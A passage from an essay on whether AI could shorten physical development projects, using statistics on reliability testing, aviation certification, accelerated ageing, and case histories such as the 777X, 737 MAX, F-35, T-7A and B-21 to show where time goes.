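| Buyer's initial probability of a flaw | Trials if the flaw causes 10% of trials to fail | Trials if it causes 1% to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 293 |
| 20% | 15 | 156 |
| 10% | 8 | 75 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |

A validated simulation, or years of good service from a similar lock, might lower the initial probability $p$ from 50% to 10% and so cut the number of trials needed by nearly three-quarters. But $p$ is the buyer's probability, so an AI's certainty about its lock does not lower it.

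An AI could earn the buyer's trust by predicting test results in advance. The first formula applies to predictions too, so 299 correct predictions in a row would support a claim of 99% accuracy at 95% confidence. But the claim would cover only designs like the ones in those tests, which excludes a radically new design.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities generally want any system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone at 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would take about 340 years to log that many hours.

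Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a similar case at NASA for flight software that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not make testing practical. For six real programs, the wait for just the last fault that needed fixing was between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

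Butler and Finelli assumed that hardly anyone could afford more than ten copies of such a system. Computing is now so much cheaper that a company could perhaps run a million copies of the software alone, which would cut the average wait to just over a year. But the test would be only as good as its simulated flights, which would have to resemble real ones, including the rare combinations of inputs that cause accidents. Something would also have to judge whether each response was right.

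Engineers instead support a claim of a one-in-a-billion failure rate by combining weaker claims. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, any one of which can fly it, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given flight. Engineers can demonstrate that rate for each computer with 2,995 trials. If the computers fail independently, the chance that all three fail on the same flight is one in a billion. But if 1% of failures affect all three at once, perhaps because of a shared programming error, that chance rises 10,000-fold, to about one in 100,000.

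So the proof depends on an argument that the parts fail independently, and no practical number of tests can confirm this at such low failure rates. The problem is worse for AI-made work, because one AI may make the same mistake in the software for all three computers, and a copy of a model may miss the errors in a design by another copy. A check by a different kind of model, or by people, would be worth more than many further checks by copies of the same model.

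### Analysis supported by test

Airliner certification already relies heavily on calculation. "The basis of [federal] certification is analysis supported by test," Boeing vice president Mark Jenks said in Air & Space Magazine's *Then & Now*. Boeing calculated the stresses on the 787's wing by computer, then pushed the wing up and used strain gauges to check that it bent as far as predicted. Engineers also loaded a 50-foot section of wing structure to 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. A test of one structure is weak evidence by itself about thousands of others, but it can show whether the calculation is right, and the calculation covers loads that the engineers didn't apply. Jenks expected to do more testing on the 787 than on earlier aircraft because Boeing had less experience with composite wings.

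"Certification by analysis" would go further and replace some of the required tests with simulations. Manufacturers typically spend 12 to 18 months flying all the manoeuvres needed for certification, according to Aerospace America, and Boeing's chief aerodynamicist hoped that analysis would eventually replace half of them, which would save six to nine months. Saving nine months would speed up the hypothetical 11-year project described earlier by a factor of only 1.07. If the company had already made all the other improvements except faster qualification, the same saving would raise the speed-up from 3.4 to 4.4.

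Some test flights are dangerous. In 2011 a Gulfstream G650 stalled just after lifting off on a test and crashed, killing all four people on board. US investigators concluded that a simulation beforehand could have shown that the target take-off speed was too low.

So far authorities have accepted analysis mainly for small changes to aircraft they already know. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes certification as still "fundamentally built upon physical testing", although companies have used analysis to certify large antenna installations since the early 2000s. The discussion group, which includes engineers from Boeing, Airbus and NASA, has invited others to calculate the loads on an antenna cover about three metres long and state how uncertain their answers are. It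 did not address how much confidence is enough, because that needs further discussion with the authorities.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, has drafted a change to its guidance on flight tests for dangerous shaking at dive speed, which is well above the speeds an airliner normally reaches. Under the draft *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes*, a company that modifies an existing aircraft may be able to skip the dive if a validated airflow simulation shows that the modification causes no new shaking, but a company with a new type of aircraft must still do the dive.

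The simulation has to predict shock waves and separated airflow accurately, which simulations tend to get wrong. If the modified aircraft produces neither, the company should validate the simulation on another shape that does. The FAA should agree to the validation cases in advance, and the company should show that whoever runs the simulation is experienced and qualified. An AI with no track record would have trouble meeting that last condition on its own, though a company with experienced engineers could presumably use such an AI.

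The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies similar judgement case by case. Aerospace America reports that the agency considers its previous experience with the company and the software, as well as how far the design departs from earlier ones. The agency lacks the staff to examine every program, so it tends to have more confidence in programs with many users, who have probably found the bugs. A new simulation that an AI wrote for one company would therefore start at a disadvantage, even if it were accurate.

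### Tests that need time to pass

Some tests are slow because they measure how a product degrades over time. Repeated loads cause fatigue, in which tiny cracks grow until the part breaks. Metal corrodes, and rubber hardens with age.

Fatigue is the easiest of these to speed up, because it depends mostly on the number of loads rather than on the years between them. If a test rig can put a wing through the loads of a whole flight in ten minutes, 90,000 flights, more than most airliners make in service, take about 20 months of continuous running. Bending the wing much faster can heat the material, and using larger loads can change how it fails.

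The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is the classic example of a misleading fatigue test. Engineers put a test section of the cabin under unusually high pressure before repeatedly pressurising it. The high pressure stretched the metal where stress was concentrated and made it more resistant to fatigue, so the section survived about 18,000 cycles. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

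US rules allow a new aircraft to be certified before its fatigue test ends, provided that no aircraft in service makes more than half as many flights as the test rig has simulated. Once the rig has simulated 20,000 flights, the limit is 10,000, which an airliner flying five times a day would take more than five years to reach. The test takes just as long, but most of it can take place after deliveries begin.

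Engineers speed up chemical ageing with heat. Many reactions follow the Arrhenius equation, under which ageing at a test temperature $T_{\text{test}}$ is faster than at the normal temperature $T_{\text{use}}$ by a factor of

$$\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

The temperatures are in kelvin and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $8.617 \times 10^{-5}$ electronvolts per kelvin. The activation energy $E_a$ measures how strongly heat speeds up the reaction.

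Suppose a lock has a rubber seal that must last ten years at 25 °C, and the maker believes the activation energy for the seal's aging is 0.7 electronvolts. At 65 °C the seal would then age about 25 times as fast, so a test of just under five months would represent ten years. If the true activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts, the seal ages only ten times as fast, and the same test represents four years. The seals would pass the test but might start failing in the fifth year of use.

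Under the maker's original assumption, raising the temperature to 105 °C would shorten the test to less than two weeks. But the rubber might melt or react in ways it never would in a door, so the test would measure the wrong kind of ageing. Heat can also dry out a part that would have corroded in damp air, making it last longer in the oven than in use.

AI could help by recognising which reaction is occurring or by spotting early signs of damage. Someone still has to measure the activation energy of a new rubber, usually by ageing samples at several temperatures. The coolest samples take the longest, and their conditions are the closest to real use. To shorten the customer's wait, the maker can sell the lock after the hot test and keep ageing other samples at room temperature, as long as it can recall the locks if those samples fail.

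### Physical and institutional time in three programmes

Boeing's 777X, a large twin-engined airliner, first flew in January 2020. Lufthansa, its first customer, now expects deliveries in the second quarter of 2027, according to ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification was heading for another delay. On Lufthansa's schedule, delivery would come more than seven years after the first flight, although certification flights normally take 12 to 18 months.

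Some of the extra time came from faults in the aircraft. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* lists problems with design and part quality, and a test flight in late 2020 in which the aircraft pitched without a command from the pilots. In August 2024 Boeing found a broken part in the structure that attaches an engine to the wing, and did not fly its test aircraft again until January 2025. A better designer might have prevented several of these problems.

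The engine's maker, GE Aerospace, also found in testing that a seal was less durable than it had expected. According to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*, GE disclosed the problem in February 2026, had found the cause by April, and began shipping engines with a redesigned seal between July and September. In mid-September it still expected to wait a few months for the FAA to certify the new part. Finding, fixing and testing the fault therefore took roughly half a year, and approval was expected to add a few more months. The FAA let certification work continue with the old seal, so both periods partly overlapped with other work.

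The institutional share of the remaining delay is harder to estimate. FAA staff did not join the 777X's test flights for certification until July 2024, four and a half years after the first flight, partly because Boeing first had to show that the aircraft was ready. In September 2026 Boeing's chief executive announced a further delay and blamed the outstanding approval of the engines, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. The public record does not show whether that approval was late because officials were slow or because the evidence was not ready.

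Boeing is turning two 747-8 airliners into the US president's aircraft under the VC-25B programme. The programme needs 80 certification plans, each explaining how to show that some aspect of the aircraft is safe. The Air Force had approved seven by October 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Boeing finished the final configuration design that same month, about six years after the programme's critical design review, so much of the delay came from design work that AI might have shortened.

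AI could also draft the other 73 plans quickly and help the Air Force read them. It could help less with the physical work. Workers are making wire bundles, correcting defects in the modified structure and repairing stress-corrosion cracks, which form when metal is under tension in a corrosive environment. The programme has no complete prototype, so it will run its tests on the two aircraft it has to deliver. Officials told GAO that the compressed test schedule was the biggest remaining risk.

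The government has shortened the schedule partly by changing who certifies that the aircraft are airworthy. That responsibility is moving from the FAA to the Air Force, which allows more flexibility but shifts risk from Boeing to the government. This change and some relaxed requirements saved time without new technology, and Boeing now plans to deliver the aircraft in mid-2028 and mid-2029.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when scrutiny is too weak. The FAA certified the first version in March 2017, about 13 months after it first flew. The aircraft had new software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond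 within seconds, and it had not made sure that the FAA understood how powerful the software had become.

US airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months. Congress then passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose newly discovered information and sets several points during certification at which the FAA must assess new systems (FAA, *N 8110.120*). The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, more than eight years after its first flight and after what the agency called "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026). It approved the larger MAX 10 in October (Vasile, *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Boeing also lost the right to issue the certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery, and the FAA fully restored that right for the 737 MAX and 787 only in July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

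Extra scrutiny accounted for only part of those eight years. Boeing also had to redesign the MAX's anti-ice system after engineers found that it could overheat the front of the engine housing and weaken the structure around it. Even so, Boeing lost many times what it had saved by certifying the first version quickly.

More flight tests of the same kind would not necessarily have prevented the crashes, because the main failure was that nobody with enough information and authority challenged Boeing's assumptions. Reviewing assumptions is mental work, and an AI reviewer with access to all the design documents might well have flagged that one faulty sensor could repeatedly push the nose down. It would have helped only if someone outside the team trying to meet the schedule had overseen it.

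### Regulators' own use of AI

The FAA has begun to use AI to review applications, starting with requests from drone operators for exceptions to the normal rules. A June 2025 presidential order gave the agency 120 days to begin. In *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, Evans suggests this could make reviews faster and more consistent, since many applications are two sentences or less and software could flag missing information when they arrive instead of weeks into the review. The FAA's internal policy forbids staff to cite AI as the authority for a decision and requires a person to check its output. Applicants also use AI to write their requests. Evans worries that a model trained on past approvals will favour applications that resemble them, which would be a particular problem for new kinds of aircraft.

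A drone waiver is very different from an airliner's certificate. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant who says the agency's AI project for air traffic is not aimed at "safety critical functions" either. For AI inside aircraft systems, JDA Solutions' *TC process merits faster processing; AI can help with speed* quotes the FAA's published position that the designer and developer are responsible, "not the AI itself". If the same principle applies to AI-made analysis, a person or company will have to take responsibility for each calculation and will want time to check it.

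Authorities are also trying to save time without AI. When existing rules do not fit a new design, the FAA has to write special conditions or grant exemptions. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* explains that this can require more data and analysis before the company knows which rules it must meet. In June 2026, the US Department of Transportation published a proposal to update the rules for airliners and their engines so that fewer designs need special conditions or exemptions. SAE's *ARP7094 Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) gives companies an agreed way to present evidence from simulations, mainly for air taxis and similar new aircraft. It does not cover structures, so it does not help companies replace a wing-loading or fatigue test with a calculation.

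## What computer-aided design did to aircraft development times

Aircraft engineers have already had one enormous improvement in their design tools. The Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1976, did about 160 million calculations a second, and the fastest of 2008 did more than a million billion. Over that period, aircraft companies replaced paper drawings with shared three-dimensional models and began to simulate airflow routinely. If better design tools were enough to shorten a physical project, aircraft development times should have fallen.

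### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, around 1980, and only 11 for the 787, about 25 years later, according to *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008). (CFD, or computational fluid dynamics, is the simulation of airflow.) The aircraft in between needed 11 to 38 wings, while the number of simulations rose about 60-fold. Boeing's other published counts differ. It put the 767's total at "more than 50" in a press release (Boeing, 2003) and mentioned as many as 60 for past aircraft in a later one. By any of these counts, Boeing cut the number of wings it had to build and test by a factor of at least four.

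*Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009) describes how Boeing's wing design methods changed. In the 1980s, designers found that they could no longer reach their drag targets by shaping a wing, testing it and trying again. They began to specify the air pressure they wanted over the wing and had a computer work out the shape that would produce it. In the 1990s, when that method also fell short on a four-engined design, they had the computer search for the shape with the least drag.

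Boeing had some evidence that it could trust these calculations. Tinoco describes a workshop where many groups computed how much a small fairing, fitted where the wing meets the body, would change an aircraft's drag. All of them finished at least a year before NASA tested the fairing. Their answers agreed only after Tinoco left out simulations with large patches of separated air or odd pressures, but NASA's wind-tunnel data then confirmed the remaining prediction. Checking a simulation can also waste time. Boeing's developers once spent nearly a year struggling to match a set of measurements, but a close match was unrealistic because the position of a shock wave depended so heavily on the exact speed and angle.

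Total time in the wind tunnel fell much less than the number of wings tested. Tinoco puts the reduction in tunnel time for developing the aircraft's shape at 50%, and Boeing still planned more than 15,000 hours of tunnel time for the 787, then called the 7E7. Besides choosing a wing, engineers have to determine the forces on every part of the aircraft and how it will respond to its controls, including in separated airflow, which simulations handle badly. In 2009 Ball described producing these data as very time-consuming and still dependent on a lot of tunnel testing.

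A single tunnel running day and night would take about 20 months to provide 15,000 hours. Four tunnels would take about five months, and Boeing was using four sites at once in 2003. Tunnel time therefore probably didn't determine the length of the project, and halving it again would have saved a few months at most.

### Airliner schedules

Development times for Boeing's airliners rose over the same period. The table counts from launch, when the company commits to building an aircraft for customers.

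| Airliner | Launch | Years to first flight | Years to airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 707 | October 1955 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 767 | July 1978 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 777 | October 1990 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 787 | April 2004 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 777X | November 2013 | 6.2 | About 13.5, if Lufthansa's forecast holds |

The 707's figures understate its development time, because Boeing had already decided to build a demonstrator for it in 1952. The 707 entered service six and a half years after that decision. Other companies' airliners now take longer to develop too. The trade publication Leeham News (2026) finds that the typical time from launch to service has doubled.

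Boeing originally planned to have the 787 in service in 2008, about four years after launch, which is almost exactly how long the 767 had taken. So even before anything went wrong, Boeing did not expect the project to be shortened by far better computers and the need to test only a seventh as many wings. Some of the time saved may not appear in the table, since Boeing was already testing wings in 2003, before the launch. But most of the work after launch is detailed design, tooling, manufacture and flight testing, which a better method of shaping wings does little to shorten.

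The 777 is a better test of computer-aided design in the broad sense. Boeing designed it entirely on computers, fitted the parts together on screen instead of in a full-size mock-up, and reported that changes and rework fell by more than half. The 777 still took slightly longer to develop than the 767, but it was much larger and therefore harder to design, so it may have taken even longer without these tools.

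The main difficulty in interpreting the record is that nobody knows how long the 787 would have taken with the tools of 1978, or whether Boeing would have attempted it. Boeing used its better tools largely to make better aircraft, as Gustafson's argument about faster computers would predict. It promised that the 787 would burn 20% less fuel per passenger than comparable airliners. An airline might well prefer that saving to getting an ordinary aircraft a year earlier.

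### What else changed for airliners

Airliners became much more complicated. In 2004 dollars, the 707 cost \$1.3 billion to develop, the 777 \$7.0 billion and the 787 \$13.4 billion, according to The Geography of Transport Systems, an online textbook. AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, attributes longer schedules to this complexity and to the time it takes to get every supplier ready.

Both problems affected the 787. Boeing gave its suppliers much more of the design and manufacturing than before, and some sent fuselage sections to the final assembly line with much of the work unfinished. Fasteners also ran short. The 787 combined a mostly composite structure with a new electrical system and new engines. BCG's *A Need for Speed in Aerospace and Defense* argues that introducing several new technologies together made delay more likely. A 2022 post on the military purchasing blog Acquisition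 Talk, *How to rejuvenate speed in the aerospace and defense sector*, calls BCG's analysis of past timelines "sloppy" but agrees with its advice to advance in small steps and use established technology.

In mid-2009, when the first 787 was almost ready to fly, a loading test on another airframe showed more strain where the wing joins the body than Boeing's computer model had predicted. Engineers had to design a reinforcement and fit it to aircraft that were already built, which delayed the first flight by about half a year. A better simulation would have avoided this delay, but it would not have relieved the shortage of bolts.

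Stricter safety rules are a weaker explanation for the 787's delay. The aircraft was already about 28 months late when it first flew and about 41 months late when it entered service, so roughly two-thirds of the delay came before flight tests for certification began. Most of the 777X's delay came after its first flight, during the long certification described earlier. Because the two aircraft were delayed mainly at different stages, removing a single bottleneck would not have put both back on schedule.

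### From the Mustang to the F-35

Military aircraft development has slowed even more. According to Victoria Coleman, the US Air Force's chief scientist, aircraft developed between 1945 and 1974 took an average of five years from the start of the programme to initial service. Coleman put the F-18 at 11 years, the B-2 bomber at 16 and the F-22 at 20 (Acquisition Talk, *Did the 5000-series lead to longer cycle time for aircraft development?*, 2021).

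| Aircraft | Starting point | Years to first flight | Years to first service or mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-51 Mustang | British order, May 1940 | 0.4 | 2 |
| P-80, an early jet fighter | Go-ahead, June 1943 | 0.5 | About 2 |
| A-12, a spy plane | Selection by the CIA, August 1959 | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| F-22 | Contracts for prototypes, October 1986 | 3.9 | 19 |
| F-35 | Development contract, October 2001 | 5.1 | 13.8 |

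The starting points are not strictly comparable. Lockheed Martin had flown a demonstrator for the F-35 before winning the development contract, so the aircraft's true development times are longer.

The early projects were quick partly because their makers accepted an unfinished product. North American Aviation built the first Mustang around an existing engine that lost power at high altitude. The aircraft became an outstanding long-range escort only after engineers fitted a different engine, and that version first flew in combat at the end of 1943, three and a half years after the order. Lockheed built the first P-80 in 143 days, using a British jet engine. Crashes in P-80s killed one of the company's test pilots in 1944 and America's highest-scoring fighter pilot, Richard Bong, in 1945. No air force today would accept such losses in peacetime to get a fighter a few years sooner.

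The A-12's quick path to first flight is harder to explain away. It took less than three years, even though the aircraft could fly at more than three times the speed of sound and its makers had to learn how to work titanium and designed it largely with slide rules. But the A-12 took another five years to reach its first mission, and engineers spent much of that time getting the engines and air inlets to work together at full speed. Its two-seat successor, the SR-71, went from first flight to an operational unit in just over a year, helped by what Lockheed had learned from the A-12's test flights.

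Four explanations for the slowdown are common, and the record supports some of them better than others.

Coleman blamed the Pentagon's acquisition rulebook, the 5000 series, and dated the slowdown from 1975. Acquisition Talk disputes part of this account, noting that the first of the rules came out in 1971. Airliners are also evidence against it, because their development slowed too and they weren't subject to the rulebook. If the rules were the main cause, they should have delayed most programmes, but Tate (2016), in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, finds that the median time for US weapons had stayed at about eight years since the late 1980s, and that only the programmes spending the most on procurement were taking longer. Tate's data leave out cancelled programmes, some of which would have been very slow.

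Complexity is a better explanation of development times. Tate describes research by Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, who scored space probes for complexity using technical details such as propulsion and instruments. More complex probes consistently took longer to develop, and nearly all the failures were probes that NASA had developed faster than their complexity would suggest. The evidence is weaker for weapons. Programmes with more listed requirements took longer when defence budgets were growing, but not when budgets were shrinking.

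Software is probably a large part of this complexity. The A-12 had almost none, while the F-35 had about 7.5 million lines of code by 2009. Tate cites a classic model in which each software project has a natural duration and fails if managers add staff to finish it much sooner. One reason is that programmers discover some of the work only by doing the rest, which is another example of serial depth. But AI could speed up software more than any other part of an aircraft's development, because it can write and test code without waiting for a workshop.

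Finally, some of the apparent delay comes from unrealistic original schedules. Tate compared each programme's original schedule with the average for its type of weapon. Programmes scheduled to take less time than average overran, typically by more than the time they were meant to save.

### The F-35's simulation laboratories

The F-35 was the largest attempt so far to replace flight tests with simulation. In late 2007 the programme cut two test aircraft and many of the planned flights, and moved more of the testing to ground laboratories. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2009), the resulting plan was to verify nearly 83% of the fighter's capabilities through simulation laboratories, a flying test bed (another aircraft carrying the F-35's electronics) and desk studies by experts, and the rest through test flights.

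The programme had reasons to expect that laboratories could replace flights on this scale. It had spent \$5 billion on simulation, and it had 18 laboratories, compared with nine for the F-22 and five for the F-16. The laboratories also used more of the aircraft's real components than earlier ones had. Having more laboratories let engineers work on several versions of the software at once, whereas those on the F-22 had to stop work on one version to correct another. The extra laboratories are an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. But GAO warned that nobody had yet shown that laboratories could replace so many flights.

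The doubts proved justified within a year. In February 2010 a congressman asked why the programme had just slipped by 13 months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Seeking the Flavor* reports that Rear Admiral David Philman mainly blamed relying too much on modelling instead of flying. The committee heard that flight results had not "necessarily validated the model", so the programme had to go back to more traditional testing until they did.

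Validating the laboratories also required flight data. The Pentagon requires accreditation, a formal finding that a laboratory or model represents the aircraft accurately enough. In April 2011 GAO reported that only 3 of the 32 laboratories and models were accredited, though the plan called for 11 by then. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, expected half of the models to be accredited only in the last year of flight testing, too late to eliminate the need for many test flights.

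The F-35 programme also had too few test aircraft that were fit to fly, which was perhaps a larger problem than its inaccurate models and one that even perfect models would not have solved. By the end of 2010 the F-35 had made 547 test flights, about a fifth of the 2,649 in the 2007 plan. Most of the test aircraft had arrived years late, and building them had taken 75% more labour than the 2007 budget allowed. The version that lands vertically was flying about 0.4 hours between failures, compared with the 1.9 hours expected by that stage. Its test aircraft spent more than half of July and August 2010 out of action for unplanned maintenance. Contractors meanwhile told GAO that early flight results agreed well with those from the ground.

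The number of flights in the plan kept rising:

| Date | Flights planned or completed |
|---|---|
| Plan in early 2009 | 4,991 |
| Plan before the change reported in April 2011 | 5,856 |
| Plan reported in April 2011 | 7,727 |
| Total at completion in April 2018 | More than 9,200 |

The final total was more than 80% above the 2009 plan. By then, according to the U.S. Navy's *F-35 Completes Comprehensive Flight Test Program* (2018), the aircraft had flown over 17,000 hours and completed more than 65,000 test points (single measurements or demonstrations under set conditions). AIN's *F-35 Program Completes Last Developmental Test Flight* (2018) reports that development had cost more than \$60 billion, 50% more than the 2001 forecast after inflation. The programme might have needed many more flights without the laboratories, so these totals do not show that simulation was useless.

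Simulation itself then became a bottleneck. Testers wanted to evaluate the F-35 in combat against dense modern air defences that no test range could reproduce, so they needed the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly simulated missions using the aircraft's real software. The programme had abandoned an earlier simulator by Lockheed Martin in 2015 and handed the job to the Navy. Pilots finished the 64 required trials on September 21, 2023, according to Military Times (2023). The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. It had once expected to do so in 2019, according to Defense One (2024), which attributes the delay to technical problems with the simulator and the COVID-19 pandemic.

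Approval came more than ten years later than originally planned, a delay that GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) attributes largely to the simulator. The armed forces did not have to wait for approval to receive aircraft. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 700 by November 2021, all officially under low-rate production. Delivering them before testing was complete meant that hundreds of fighters might have to be modified if the tests revealed a serious fault.

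AI might have shortened this delay considerably, since a simulator is mostly software. Engineers would still have had to check it against real flights and what was known of enemy weapons, but they could have started years earlier.

### The T-7A

The Air Force's T-7A trainer, made by Boeing and the Swedish company Saab, was for a time the strongest example of the benefits of digital engineering, which means developing a product around shared computer models instead of documents and drawings. Boeing took it from computer design to first flight in 36 months, according to the company's *T-7A Red Hawk, straight and level* (2021). By the end of 2020, the two prototypes had made more than 300 flights. In Boeing's *Computer screen to first flight in three years* (2020), a test pilot recalls that the first flight was calm because the crew had already flown the same software many times in a simulator.

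Three years is not especially fast for a trainer. The Air Force ordered the T-38, which the T-7A is meant to replace, in 1956. It first flew in the spring of 1959 and entered service in 1961. Its maker, Northrop, had already been working on a related light fighter but had no modern computer models.

Flight testing of the T-7A revealed wing rock, a slight roll that occurs at high angles of attack when one wing starts to stall before the other. Boeing credits its digital methods, and the two realistic prototypes it already had flying, with exposing the problem early. Aviation Week wrote in 2021 that Boeing had installed a software fix and that the discovery raised new questions about the company's claims about its design process. According to Janes (2021), an Air Force spokesman said that extra tests for wing rock, parts shortages and early design delays had all delayed the production decision.

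The escape system caused more trouble. It has to shatter the canopy and eject both crew members safely, whatever their size. Engineers check this in sled tests, firing dummies from a cockpit section that rockets push along a track. The original design did not meet the Air Force's minimum safety standards, and GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* reported in May 2023 that the service would not yet let its pilots fly the test aircraft. Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* reported that more than 15 months had passed between a sled test in late 2021 and the next successful one, in February 2023, and that officials wanted at least seven more.

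With tests that far apart, an AI that redesigned the canopy overnight would have saved very little time unless the new design worked the first time or someone also prepared the next test sooner. The final qualification series began in April 2025. It requires five successful sled tests, and the programme had run two by that August, according to DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*.

DOT&E also says that its final evaluation will not use data from the two prototypes, which began flying in 2016, because they are "substantially different" from the five test aircraft that the Air Force later ordered. Boeing designed and flew a demonstrator in three years, but turning it into an aircraft that the Air Force could accept was a separate and much longer job.

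GAO now expects most developmental testing to finish by April 2028 and tests of the less important requirements to continue until May 2029. If the design started in late 2013, three years before the first flight, the project will have taken a little over 14 years by April 2028. Had Boeing needed no time to reach first flight, the whole project would have been less than 1.3 times as fast. Some of the 11 years after the first flight had nothing to do with engineering, since Boeing's prototypes were flying for nearly two years before the Air Force chose a winner and signed a contract.

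### Two readings of the T-7A

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that digital design had been "over-hyped". He called it a very efficient replacement for piles of documents, but said it did not improve engineers' knowledge of how an unfamiliar design would behave: "You end up having to do testing just as we always had."

Alternatively, the T-7A programme may never have really tried digital engineering. GAO's assessment shows that the programme uses a digital model but does not plan to build a digital twin, a virtual copy of the aircraft that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. It also does not plan a digital thread, which would link such data across design, testing and maintenance. GAO thinks these tools could have reduced the risk of starting production before testing is complete. The latest delays also happened because the programme needed more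 engineering analysis than expected, its software took longer to finish, and a lack of spare parts and problems with maintenance staff kept test aircraft on the ground. Money may also have contributed, since Boeing bid too low and had lost more than \$1 billion on the work by 2023.

Kendall seems to be right about the early faults. A digital twin depends on data from a real aircraft, so Boeing could not have used one to predict wing rock before the first flight, and simulations are worst at predicting the kind of airflow involved. The second reading better explains the recent delays, which are weak evidence about whether simulation works. AI could plausibly have shortened the engineering analysis and the software work, and perhaps led to spare parts being ordered earlier. Neither reading suggests that drawing the aircraft faster would have brought it into service much sooner.

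### The B-21 and the uncrewed fighters

The B-21, a stealth bomber from Northrop Grumman, is the usual example of digital engineering done well. The company built the first aircraft to fly on the production line, with the same tools as later ones, so it avoided the gap between demonstrator and production aircraft that the T-7A had. Northrop Grumman has said that the B-21's test flights closely match its models' predictions. A second aircraft joined the tests in September 2025, and at the start of 2026 the Air Force still expected the first B-21s to reach their base in South Dakota in 2027.

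The B-21 has not been a fast project, however. Northrop Grumman won the contract in October 2015, and the bomber first flew in November 2023, eight years later and about two years after a date Air Force officials had once mentioned. Its predecessor, the B-2, took slightly less than eight years from contract to first flight in the 1980s. The B-2 reached its base about 12 years after the contract, and the B-21 should take about as long. The B-21 does seem to show that a company can build a very complex aircraft without the overruns of the F-35. Much of the programme is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this is due to computer models and how much to proven components and stable requirements.

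Two uncrewed fighters have reached first flight much faster. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes of aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, after 16 months, and Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew that October, after 18 months. Both companies had a head start, because General Atomics had already flown a closely related aircraft and Anduril had bought a smaller company that had been working on the YFQ-44A's design for several years.

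These aircraft also needed less testing. Without a pilot, they need no ejection seat, canopy or oxygen supply. On the T-7A, the oxygen system alone requires ten tests on the ground and 100 hours in flight. Anduril chose an engine from a family that already powered business jets. Because the aircraft are cheap and carry no crew, the Air Force can buy some before the design is perfect and improve the next batch.

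The plan for the uncrewed fighters called for a production decision in fiscal year 2026 and aircraft in service before the end of the decade. If the Air Force keeps to that schedule, they will go from contract to service in about half the time the F-35 took. The T-7A and the A-12 are reasons for caution, since both flew within three years but took far longer to become useful. For the uncrewed fighters, the slowest part may be proving that their software can be trusted with weapons, which no earlier aircraft program has had to do in quite the same way.

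## How fast weapons have been developed, in peace and in war

Other weapons are also slow to develop, not only aircraft. In July 2026 GAO reported that major US weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. The 43 programmes that had already delivered one took 132 months on average, and 17 others expected to take 149. The second average will probably rise, because GAO had to leave out six programmes with no new delivery date, and eight more have postponed tests or production decisions without moving their delivery dates to match.

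During the Second World War, the US Army took over a project to build an atomic bomb and had one ready three years later. Wartime projects like this can show which delays remain even when a government is desperate.

### Where the years go

No public source divides the 12 years into design, building, testing and waiting. The nearest substitute is a breakdown of cost. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites a RAND estimate that testing and evaluation account for 21% of development spending on fixed-wing aircraft and 15% on guided weapons. Testing's share of the schedule could be quite different, because a programme may spend little while it waits for a test.

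GAO does describe what went wrong in individual programmes, which gives some idea of what faster design could change.

| Programme | Main trouble | Likely help from faster design |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation frigate | The Navy ordered six ships before finishing the basic design, then cut the class from 20 ships to two | Large |
| GPS ground control software | Over 13 years and \$7 billion of development, with too little attention to users, before cancellation | Large |
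| New helicopter engine | Trouble with manufacturing, extra time to fit the engine to two helicopters, and a budget request with no money in it | Some |
| Army hypersonic missile | Faults that appeared in flight tests, then slow production | Some |
| Soldiers' augmented-reality headset | Soldiers found it hard to wear and no better than existing equipment, so nearly 10,000 units are going into storage | Small without earlier trials |
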